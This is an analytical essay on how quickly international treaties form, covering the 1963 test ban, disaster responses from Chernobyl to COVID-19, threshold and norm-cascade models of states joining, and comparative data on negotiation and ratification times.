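Radioactive fallout had also created the demand for a ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In October 1958 the three countries began negotiating a ban on all tests and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

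The main obstacle was checking for secret underground tests, because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. By the spring of 1963 they had cut their demand from about 20 inspections a year to seven, while the Soviets offered three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

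The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more interested in a nuclear test ban treaty, but six months later they still disagreed about inspections. In *The President's News Conference* of 24 April, Kennedy (1963) said he was "not overly sanguine" about an agreement. When a reporter asked on 8 May whether he shared the "general feeling" that the prospects for a test ban were zero, Kennedy replied, "I am not hopeful at all."

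In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced new talks in Moscow. Three days later, *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, welcomed the talks but called success "far from certain". It also predicted that the Soviets would not sign a treaty unless it covered every type of explosion.

The American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, held their first meeting with Khrushchev on 15 July, according to the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963). On 25 July, negotiators initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

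Kennedy had announced the talks as an attempt to ban all tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors on Soviet territory, which had blocked agreement for almost five years. The United States had suggested a similar limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev had rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. He had also wanted a non-aggression pact between the Soviet and Western alliances, but Harriman concluded during the talks that Khrushchev would sign without one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

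The limited treaty was a positive surprise, and the evidence for this is better than for most of the older cases. The Press predicted specifically what Moscow would refuse, and it was wrong within six weeks. Kennedy's pessimism is harder to assess. He knew more than almost anyone about the negotiations, but he gave no probability and may have wanted to put pressure on Khrushchev. He was also talking mainly about a ban with inspections, and he was right about that, since governments did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996 and it is still not in force.

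How much the missile crisis contributed is uncertain. Burr and Montford give more direct credit to private messages between the leaders and to Kennedy's June speech. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which was developing its own bomb, and Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The crisis may have made the leaders more willing to compromise, but it did not determine the terms.

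Kennedy told reporters that more than 90 governments had signed by 12 September. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that negotiated it, which was a gain for public health. But France and China refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere, while the superpowers developed new weapons through routine underground tests.

### Disasters without a quick treaty

Seven years before Chernobyl, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, although very little radiation escaped. Other governments asked for information and reviewed their own rules, but fixing an American regulatory failure did not require a treaty. The IAEA reviewed its voluntary safety standards and, in 1982, set up teams of experts to examine plants at the host country's request.

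The Option Space describes how the accident still influenced later cooperation. American power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl, nuclear operators used it as the model for a worldwide association.

The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments responded only with a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance, so any new treaty would have had to address a harder issue, such as reactor safety.

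COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these accidents, and governments are still negotiating over it. In December 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic, they decided to write a pandemic agreement. They were supposed to finish by the 2024 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Outcome of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Body*, but did not adopt the agreement until 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists 11 abstentions, including Russia, Italy and Poland. The United States did not take part.

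The negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement had postponed the most difficult question to an annex. It concerns what countries should receive for sharing samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses and other pathogens, which companies use to make vaccines and treatments. African governments want to keep control over this material and to bind its users to share the benefits from an early stage. The EU prefers a more flexible system based on existing laboratories and databases, and warns that rigid contracts could slow research. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that both sides presented detailed models in July 2026, but the negotiators chose neither.

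The annex was due at the assembly in May 2026, but the assembly gave the negotiators another year. After a round in September ended without consensus, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported an understanding among some delegations that there was no reason to rush. On 13 November governments again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished (Particle.news, *WHO Members Extend Talks on Pathogen-Sharing Rules, Delaying Pandemic Accord*, 2026).

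Governments have changed health rules more quickly than they have written new ones. They revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak, and again in 2024, after COVID-19. The 2014 Ebola epidemic led to many calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement.

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste followed a series of dumping scandals, including one in 1986 over toxic waste that a Swiss-based company had sent to Italy. Kummer Peiry writes that Switzerland proposed negotiations in 1987, and governments adopted the convention in 1989.

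| Event | Main international response | Time from event to an agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | about 9 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | voluntary safety reviews | no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | notification and assistance conventions | 5 months |
| Toxic waste scandal, 1986 | Basel Convention | about 3 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | non-binding action plan | no treaty |
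| COVID-19, from early 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | more than 5 years, with the annex unfinished |

### A comparison of warning shots

The Option Space has tried to explain why only some of these events led to agreements. Its authors were interested in whether an AI incident could have the same effect, and they call such events "warning shots", meaning events that make an extreme future risk seem real to politicians and the public. They conclude that a warning shot is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions are already in place:

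- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests are aligned.
- Technical or policy solutions are available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions, according to this account. The harm from Three Mile Island stayed in one country. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the harm was global and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disputed the origin of the virus and put their own populations first.

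The main cases were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. They were chosen because they were well documented, often came up in discussions of AI governance and had led to different amounts of cooperation. Including failures was sensible because it avoids the worst form of selection bias, which is studying only successes. But often-cited events are usually famous, so the comparison cannot show how often disasters in general lead to treaties.

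Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in how much harm it caused abroad, the political pressure on the government responsible, and the gap it exposed in international law. Any of these could explain the different results. Political alignment is particularly hard to judge independently, because the clearest sign that governments' interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement. The paper acknowledges that the conditions overlap and describes its list as a "rough map" that cannot predict outcomes.

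Some of the comparison's classifications are also doubtful. DuPont had no finished CFC substitute when governments agreed the Montreal Protocol and still opposed mandatory cuts, yet the comparison treats profitable substitutes as already available. The dispute over the origin of the COVID-19 virus may have damaged trust, but it does not explain why Africa and the EU disagree about contracts for sharing samples.

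Two fast agreements from outside the comparison suggest that some of the conditions are unnecessary. No international organisation drafted the test ban, though one was less needed because three governments could settle it among themselves. The United States and Russia agreed a plan for Syria within a month of the Ghouta attack, even though nearly all the victims were inside the country. Both agreements did have a solution ready, since Washington had already proposed a limited test ban and the OPCW already ran an inspection system.

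A better test would start with a list of serious disasters, chosen without regard to what followed, then count how many led to a treaty and how soon. Researchers would also need to judge the five conditions from records made before each outcome was known.

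## Models of why states join in a rush

A disaster can change many governments' minds at once, but governments also watch one another. Twenty states ratified the landmine ban in three months of 1998, and 31 countries joined the Paris Agreement on a single day in September 2016. Social scientists have modeled how such rushes can happen when each actor's decision to join depends on how many others already have.

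### One threshold and ten states

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used riots as his main example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be rioting before he joins in. At that point he begins to gain more than he loses by joining, partly because the police are less likely to catch him in a large crowd. The same idea applies to other yes-or-no decisions, including whether to join a treaty. A state's threshold is the number of other states that must join before it does, which is different from the entry threshold that negotiators write into a treaty.

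Granovetter used a crowd of 100 as his example, but ten states are enough to show how the model works. The table shows how many members each state wants to see before it joins.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Final members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

State A joins regardless of what the others do. In the top row, B and C will each join only once there are two members, so nobody follows A and the treaty stays at one member. In the bottom row, B needs only one member, so it follows A. That makes two members, which is enough for C to join, then D, and so on until all ten states are in.

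The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a survey of governments' average willingness to join would barely detect the difference. Granovetter warned against inferring what people wanted from what a crowd did. He imagined two almost identical crowds, with newspapers blaming one riot on radicals and the other on a lone troublemaker.

The general rule is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of actors who have joined by time t and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. Joining stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he spread the thresholds out, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

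Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used data from 18 Korean villages to predict how many women in five other villages would adopt family planning. The threshold model beat standard methods only when the women's backgrounds explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds. Some of that background information would not have been available in advance, so the test was not a true forecast.

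The model is also little use when people react to the same outside event, as when a crowd puts up umbrellas in the rain. Some treaty rushes are partly like this. The countries that joined the Paris Agreement together did so at a UN ceremony, so the shared date alone does not show that they influenced one another.

### Hidden readiness to join

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why revolutions surprise people. People who dislike their government often hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. They weigh the rewards of publicly backing the stronger side against the discomfort of misrepresenting their views. As they come to expect more support for the opposition, more of them find it worthwhile to back it openly.

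In one of Kuran's examples, everyone publicly supports the government. If people expect less than 20% of the population to back the opposition, any support for the opposition fades. If they expect more than 20%, everyone eventually joins the opposition. The government would look just as secure if the threshold were 90%.

Even well-informed people misjudged the revolutions Kuran studied. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran wrote the article before the East European revolutions of 1989, which also surprised leaders, participants and observers. He later explained those revolutions the same way.

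In this model, growing private discontent makes a revolution possible, but something must also change what people expect others to do or what they gain by switching. A government might similarly come to favour a treaty but still oppose it in public, because moving first would be costly or would weaken its bargaining position. India, for example, resisted a deadline for ratifying the Paris Agreement in September 2016, then ratified within weeks. It may already have been privately willing to ratify, or it may have changed its mind, and only internal records from before the decision could settle which.

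States also differ from Kuran's citizens in ways that make surprise less likely. Diplomats can sound one another out in private, and there are fewer than 200 governments to ask. Kuran assumes that each person has too little influence to affect the outcome, which is untrue of the United States or China.

### Treaties that tip

Granovetter did not try to explain where thresholds come from. The economist Scott Barrett has written about "tipping treaties", which themselves help to create thresholds. Joining such a treaty is not in a state's interest while membership is small, but it is once membership passes a certain point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) use a five-player game in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* to show that trade restrictions can have this effect.

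Suppose five countries can each join an agreement to cut pollution. Each country that joins gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2, while each country that stays out saves 5. Each country also earns 3 from free trade with each of the other four. If the agreement includes a trade link, members and non-members put tariffs on each other's goods and lose the gains from that trade. The table shows one country's payoff by how many of the others have joined.

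| Other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade link, join | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| No trade link, stay out | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Trade link, join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade link, stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the link, a country's payoff is always 3 higher if it stays out, although all five countries would be better off if they all joined. With the link, a country does better outside if two others have joined (15 versus 12), but better inside if three others have (17 versus 14).

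The tipping point is half the number of other countries, plus the gain from not cutting pollution divided by twice the value of trade with one country. Here that is 2 + 3/6, or 2.5 other members. If trade with each country were worth only 1, the tipping point would be 3.5, and a country would benefit from joining only after all four others had.

In a model with identical countries, each needs the same number of others to join before joining is worthwhile, so none wants to go first. Membership can therefore stay at zero even though every country would gain from a full agreement. If the treaty takes effect only when ratifications reach this tipping point, going first is no longer a risk, because countries that ratify early have no duties until then.

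Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Germany, who played in groups of five for small sums of money. In some sessions, any single player could impose the trade link. With the lower tipping point, 19 of 20 groups tried the link, and 15 of them coordinated very successfully. With the higher tipping point, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. In other sessions, the link applied only if enough players to reach the tipping point voted for it, and those players then had to contribute. Nearly all the groups that adopted the link by vote succeeded, though a quarter of the groups facing the higher tipping point never adopted it.

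Evidence from real treaties is consistent with these models. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on environmental treaties by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, describes a study of 55 agreements in which those that required a minimum level of participation before entering into force tended to attract more ratifications. This correlation may not be causal, because negotiators may set such thresholds when they already expect many states to join.

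The Montreal Protocol, which banned trade in CFCs with non-members, is the best-known example of a tipping treaty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research by Wagner, who found that, because of the trade limits, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify. Shared technical standards can have a similar effect. Under the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, coastal states had reason to bar oil tankers that did not meet its standard from their ports. The more states did this, the less useful those tankers became.

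Many problems have the opposite structure, in which growing membership makes staying out more attractive. Take the same pollution payoffs without any trade, and let the members decide together whether to cut:

- Two members would get 4 each by cutting, which is less than the 5 each gets by doing nothing. They do not cut.
- Three members get 6 each, so they cut. If one left, the other two would stop and it would get only 5, so it stays.
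- A fourth country would get 8 by joining, but it already gets 11 outside.

The agreement stops at three members, however many countries there are. Under the general condition in *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, an agreement is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. When stable membership is this small, a few early ratifications are no sign that a rush is coming, and may even give other states a reason to wait.

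A known danger point can also make cooperation worthwhile. If a large emitter is confident that others will do most of what is needed to avoid a climate catastrophe, its own cuts may be enough to make up the rest. But according to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, this incentive can disappear when countries do not know where the danger point is, which again gives each a reason to leave the cuts to others.

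### Norm cascades

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink put more weight on what states consider proper behaviour. In their account, campaigners first persuade a critical mass of governments to adopt a new norm. A norm cascade follows, in which other governments adopt the norm more quickly because they want to be seen as legitimate, to fit in with their peers and to think well of themselves. Eventually governments take it for granted and stop debating it.

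Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls Convention, an early American women's rights meeting held in 1848, it took until 1930 for 20 states to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. They suggest that cascades rarely begin before about a third of states have adopted a norm, but that some states matter more than others. About 60 governments, roughly a third of the world's, supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, decided to back the ban in mid-1997.

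Petrova, who studied the landmine and cluster munition bans, argues that campaigners and leading states engineered both cascades. In her view, opposition from great powers can even help a new norm begin to spread.

A sudden increase in signatures is weak evidence of a cascade. States signed the landmine treaty at the same time because that was when it opened for signature. The evidence is better for women's suffrage, because countries' reasons for adopting it seem to have changed. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage groups at home, but some did afterwards.

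The best evidence that states join a treaty because others have would be states that had opposed it on record and changed position after others joined, with no new government, payment or threat to explain the change. Internal documents in which officials cited the growing membership as a reason would also help. Britain's change of policy on landmines is a poor example because it followed a change of government.

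The one-third figure is not much use for forecasting, because Finnemore and Sikkink derived it from norms that spread. A forecaster would also need to know how many norms reached a third of states and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that many new norms never reach a tipping point and that nobody had a theory of when tipping would occur.

### What forecasters can infer

Suppose a forecaster knows that the ten states have thresholds between 0 and 9, but not which state has which. If each threshold is equally likely to be any of those numbers, independently of the others, the chances are:

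| Final members | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 48% |
| 2 to 8 | 28% |
| 9 | 0% |
| 10 | 24% |

A forecaster should therefore give full membership a 24% chance. If all ten states then join, most people will be surprised, but the forecaster will not have made a mistake. The average outcome is 3.7 members, but the treaty ends up with three or four members less than 10% of the time. A single best guess is a poor forecast here because the most likely results are at the two extremes.

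Early news should change the forecast a great deal. The chance that all ten states will join is 24% at the start, 46% once two have joined, and 68% once five have. These numbers depend on the assumed spread of thresholds, which nobody knows for a real treaty.

Near misses should also be common. When Granovetter drew crowds of 100 at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, just over half of the crowds ended with one rioter or none. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turned Kuran's theory into a computer simulation, in which sweeping cascades were also rare. A treaty that stalls because one state wanted two partners instead of one before joining will look as if it could never have succeeded.

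People also misremember the rushes that happen. Kuran argues that revolutions seem inevitable afterwards because hidden grievances come into the open and participants exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. Historians then look for large causes and overlook the small events that started the rush. He cites experiments in which people trained to avoid hindsight bias could reduce it but not eliminate it.

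Publishing a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Kuran notes that announcing that a revolution is likely could start one, or prompt the government to prevent it. Campaigners who in October 1996 confidently predicted a landmine ban may have been trying to persuade hesitant governments that others would join.

These models do not show that forecasters are too pessimistic. A forecaster who gave every treaty like the ten-state example a 5% chance of full membership would be badly wrong, but a single rush could not reveal the error, because rushes would sometimes happen even if 5% were right. The error would show only over many forecasts, if about a quarter of the treaties reached full membership.

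## How fast and slow treaties differ

Threshold models suggest why states may join a treaty in a rush, but they don't show how long treaties usually take. Measuring that requires records of many negotiations, which few researchers have collected. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) introduced a dataset of 170 negotiations in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* and described systematic research on the subject as "seriously lacking".

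The available figures make some famous cases look less exceptional. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the 1996 nuclear test ban about as quickly as the Montreal Protocol, but both then stalled at ratification.

### How long negotiations take

The best count of failed negotiations covers trade. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) lists every attempt by the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2020 to negotiate a preferential trade agreement, in which countries lower trade barriers for one another. It includes an attempt if the governments had announced talks and held at least one round. It counts an attempt as a failure if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12.

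The median negotiation took 18 months, but 46% of attempts failed. The failed talks lasted at least 161 years in total, or about five years each. A forecaster who studied only the 35 agreements that the two countries ratified would miss these failures. The count still leaves out proposals that never led to talks, which Konken considers impossible to list in full.

Moser and Rose found that 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 took an average of 28 months to negotiate, with large variation. Their sample included only completed agreements.

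Trade talks usually involve few countries, so they are a poor guide to global treaties. Dates in Kummer Peiry's survey allow a rough comparison for seven environmental agreements, counting from the year governments began negotiating the text to the year they adopted it:

- about one year for the 1992 climate convention
- two years for the Basel Convention on hazardous waste
- three years each for the conventions on biodiversity and mercury
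- four years each for the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms and the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling
- five years for the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources

The median negotiating time for the seven treaties is three years. The Montreal Protocol took two and a half years from the decision in Vienna to seek one, which is close to normal. It was quicker than all seven only if counted from the Geneva talks of December 1986. The landmine ban was clearly fast, taking less than a year from Axworthy's invitation. The Paris Agreement took four years from its mandate in December 2011, longer than most of the seven.

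*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with one. Governments may bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer. The landmine ban has no end date, which makes its quick negotiation more impressive.

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. Konken found that a change of government during trade talks made failure more likely. But long talks are more likely to span an election, so the change of government may not always be the cause.

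### How long treaties take to enter into force

Records are better for the years after adoption, because the UN publishes the date of each ratification. The table from Knowledge Ecology International covers 50 treaties, 29 of them on intellectual property. It wrongly lists the landmine ban as entering into force in 2009 instead of 1999. With that corrected, the table has complete dates for 19 treaties on subjects other than intellectual property.

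Two environmental datasets instead measure how long individual countries take to join. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, averaged the delays of 31 European parties. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) used 4,467 ratification dates worldwide.

| Source | Sample | Typical time from adoption | Spread | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Ecology International | 19 treaties outside intellectual property | median 1.8 years to entry into force | 0.8 to 10.7 years, with the middle half between 1.4 and 3.0 | failed talks and treaties not yet in force |
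| Knowledge Ecology International | 29 intellectual property treaties | median 3.6 years to entry into force | 0.5 to 12.2 years | failed talks and treaties not yet in force |
| Korula | 61 environmental treaties, 1972–1992 | average 4.2 years for a European party to be bound | country averages from 3.0 to 6.5 years | failed talks and treaties not yet in force |
| *Environmental ratification moves* | 51 environmental treaties, 1958–2018 | varies by treaty | medians include 0.9 years for Paris and 13.2 for a 1997 convention on rivers | failed talks and states that never ratified |

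All these figures make treaties look faster than they are. Korula excluded the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it had not entered into force ten years after its adoption. That convention now has 172 parties, according to the United Nations' *Treaties Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The convention on court choice is missing from the medians for the same reason, and it eventually took more than ten years to enter into force.

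Some treaties never take effect, including a 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica listed in IEADB. The Union of International Associations reports that 10 of 53 inter-American treaties were not in force in July 1984.

The Paris Agreement stands out in the data on individual countries. Its median ratification delay was 328 days, exactly the time between its adoption and entry into force, so about half of its eventual members had joined by the day it took effect.

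### The main cases compared

The table's last column shows how many of the 19 treaties outside intellectual property entered into force faster. The landmine ban is one of the 19.

| Treaty | Decision to negotiate to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Faster treaties among the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | 4 months | 1 month | 0 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | almost 5 years | 2 months | 0 |
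| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 4 years | 11 months | 2 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2½ years | 15½ months | 3 |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | 11½ months | 17½ months | 6 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 3 years 4 months | 21 months | 8 |
| High Seas Treaty, 2023 | 5½ years | 2 years 7 months | 13 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | about 8 years | 4 years 8 months | 16 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months | 17 |
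| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 2 years 8 months | not in force after 30 years | 19 |
| Plastics treaty | no text, after a mandate in March 2022 | – | – |

The landmine ban is known for its speed because it was negotiated quickly. It entered into force only slightly faster than the median treaty, and the conventions on disability rights and cultural diversity were a little quicker. The Arms Trade Treaty was also close to the median. Campaigners called it one of the fastest arms agreements, a group that tends to be slow.

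The Paris Agreement, by contrast, was negotiated fairly slowly but entered into force very quickly. Only the nuclear accident convention was exceptionally fast at both stages.

### What speeds up ratification

Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, studied how 203 countries responded to 52 environmental treaties between 1975 and 2017. The study estimates the chance that a country will ratify a treaty on any given day if it has not already done so, and how that chance changes with the country's circumstances.

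Countries that had signed a treaty were 49% more likely to ratify it on a given day than countries that had not. The effect was larger in poorer countries (56%) than in richer ones (27%). It made no significant difference whether the government that signed had also negotiated the treaty.

When Nazarova allowed the effect of signing to change over time, signatories were 3.7 times as likely as non-signatories to ratify immediately after adoption, but this advantage disappeared after about eight years. Signing may not cause ratification, because governments tend to sign treaties they already plan to join, but a signature that is several years old is still a weak reason to expect ratification soon.

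Other effects were smaller:

- Each additional point on a 21-point democracy scale raised the daily chance of ratification by 1.5%. The most democratic countries were therefore about 35% more likely to ratify than the most autocratic.
- Each additional $1,000 of income per person raised it by 0.7%.
- Openness to trade and the time until the next election had no detectable effect.

Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, examined 350 treaties deposited with the UN since 1945. Countries with left-wing leaders generally ratified faster than those with right-wing leaders, but the difference appeared only in democracies and only during the Cold War, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast today.

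The treaty itself seems to matter more than the country. The median ratification delay for the convention on rivers was almost fifteen times that for the Paris Agreement, a far larger difference than any of the country characteristics above would explain. Korula cites research by Bertram Spector, who found that complex environmental agreements took longer to ratify. Agreements that affected business probably also took longer, because companies organised against them at home. The Montreal Protocol regulated a large industry and was still ratified quickly, but by then American manufacturers had accepted international controls.

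### Four slow or stalled cases

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on the emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions and Russia for 17.4%.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9%. Without Russia they would have accounted for only 46.5%, so Russia could now block the treaty alone. Russia ratified it in November 2004, reportedly in exchange for support for joining the World Trade Organization, according to *Environmental ratification moves*. The protocol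 took effect the following February.

Governments agreed to an amendment setting new Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, but it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the targets expired. The protocol is still in force but has no current emissions targets.

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994. The conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia therefore took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. But India can still keep the treaty from entering into force, because it is one of 44 named states with nuclear reactors that must all ratify it.

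The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 ratifications missing, including those of the United States and China. The United Nations still listed the treaty as not in force in 2026.

In March 2022 governments agreed to write a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. They missed that deadline when talks in Busan, South Korea, ended without an agreed text, and another session in Geneva in August 2025 ended the same way. In February 2026 they met for a day to elect a new chair.

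Many governments want the plastics treaty to limit production, while several oil-producing states want it to focus on waste. Delegates have never settled whether they can decide by vote, so a minority can prevent agreement. The talks could still succeed despite these failures. Kummer Peiry lists the Basel and Vienna conventions and the Paris Agreement among negotiations that nearly collapsed, but that list includes only talks that recovered.

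The High Seas Treaty protects marine life in waters outside any country's control. The UN General Assembly created a working group on the subject in 2004, but governments did not order formal negotiations until December 2017. They adopted the text in June 2023, after the pandemic had delayed the talks. Any 60 states could bring it into force, and it took effect on 17 January 2026.

Kyoto and the test ban were negotiated quickly but ratified slowly. The High Seas Treaty was negotiated slowly and ratified at a fairly ordinary pace, while the plastics talks have not produced a text to ratify. A measure that would have helped one of these efforts might not have helped the others.

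### Testing the common features

People who study fast treaties have proposed several features that might explain their speed. The table compares five fast cases (Montreal, landmines, Paris, nuclear accident notification and the partial test ban) with five slow ones (chemical weapons, Kyoto, the comprehensive test ban, plastics and the High Seas Treaty).

| Feature | Fast cases that had it | Slow cases that had it |
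|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Montreal, partial test ban | comprehensive test ban |
| Available substitutes | landmines, partial test ban, and in part Montreal and Paris | in part plastics and the comprehensive test ban |
| A leading state | nearly all | nearly all |
| No veto in the negotiations | landmines | High Seas, and the final vote on the comprehensive test ban |
| Reachable entry threshold | all five | chemical weapons, High Seas |
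| Groundwork already done | all five | all except perhaps plastics |
| A deadline for the text | Montreal, landmines, Paris | Kyoto, comprehensive test ban, plastics |

The number of producers does not reliably predict how fast a treaty arrives. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which gave negotiators fewer interests to satisfy. But agreements on landmines, which about 50 states had produced, and greenhouse gases, which every country emits, also came quickly. Very few states have ever tested a nuclear weapon, yet the comprehensive test ban is the slowest treaty in the comparison. Having few producers can also slow a treaty, because each one's refusal matters more.

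Substitutes more clearly help treaties arrive quickly. The partial test ban left governments free to test underground, and armies that gave up landmines kept other weapons. The Montreal Protocol had only part of this advantage, because companies developed many CFC replacements after the treaty. The nuclear accident convention needed no substitute.

**Having a leading state** is too common to distinguish fast treaties from slow ones. Switzerland promoted the treaties on hazardous waste and mercury, and Kummer Peiry credits Ethiopia with leading the push for the Cartagena Protocol. Norway and Rwanda have led a coalition for a strong plastics treaty. Leading states can put a subject on the agenda, but some of their proposals still wait years for formal talks.

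Negotiators reached most of the fast agreements by consensus, even though this gave each country a veto. A veto can delay a treaty when a determined opponent stays in the negotiations. The landmine ban's sponsors avoided this problem by allowing decisions by vote and accepting that some large powers would stay away. The Bonn Convention on migratory species also went to a vote. The United States and Argentina first voted against it, then changed their votes to abstentions.

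The entry threshold's link to speed is the easiest to explain, because a treaty's rules determine how many states can keep it out of force. More than 100 states would have had to refuse to join to block the landmine ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the High Seas Treaty. As few as three (China, the United States and Russia) could have blocked the Paris Agreement, and two could have blocked the Kyoto Protocol. A single state can block the comprehensive test ban.

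Even the entry-into-force threshold does not completely separate the fast treaties from the slow ones. Any one of the three original parties could have blocked the partial test ban, but all three had just negotiated it and wanted it. The Chemical Weapons Convention had an easy threshold and still took more than four years to enter into force. A threshold is therefore most likely to hold up a treaty when it depends on states that already oppose it. India's opposition was obvious when governments adopted the comprehensive test ban. Kyoto's prospects were harder to judge in 1997, because no single country could have blocked it then.

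Work done before formal talks begin can shorten them, as the IAEA's guidelines did after Chernobyl, but it does not guarantee a quick result. Governments adopted voluntary guidelines on ship recycling in 2003, before negotiating the Hong Kong Convention. The convention still did not enter into force until June 2025, 16 years after it was adopted, because it needed ratification by states with 40% of the world's merchant shipping and enough recycling capacity.

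Negotiators met their deadlines for the texts of both the Kyoto Protocol and the comprehensive test ban, so meeting a negotiating deadline doesn't mean that ratification will be quick. The Paris Agreement had a different kind of deadline after its adoption, because an American election and the first meeting of its members were approaching. Deadlines may also partly reflect confidence, since governments are more willing to set them when they expect to agree.

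None of the seven features is present in every fast case and absent from every slow one. Substitutes and reachable thresholds are the most promising, though they probably help at different stages. Substitutes make governments more willing to accept a text, while a reachable threshold stops a few opponents from holding up the others.

### How much ten cases can establish

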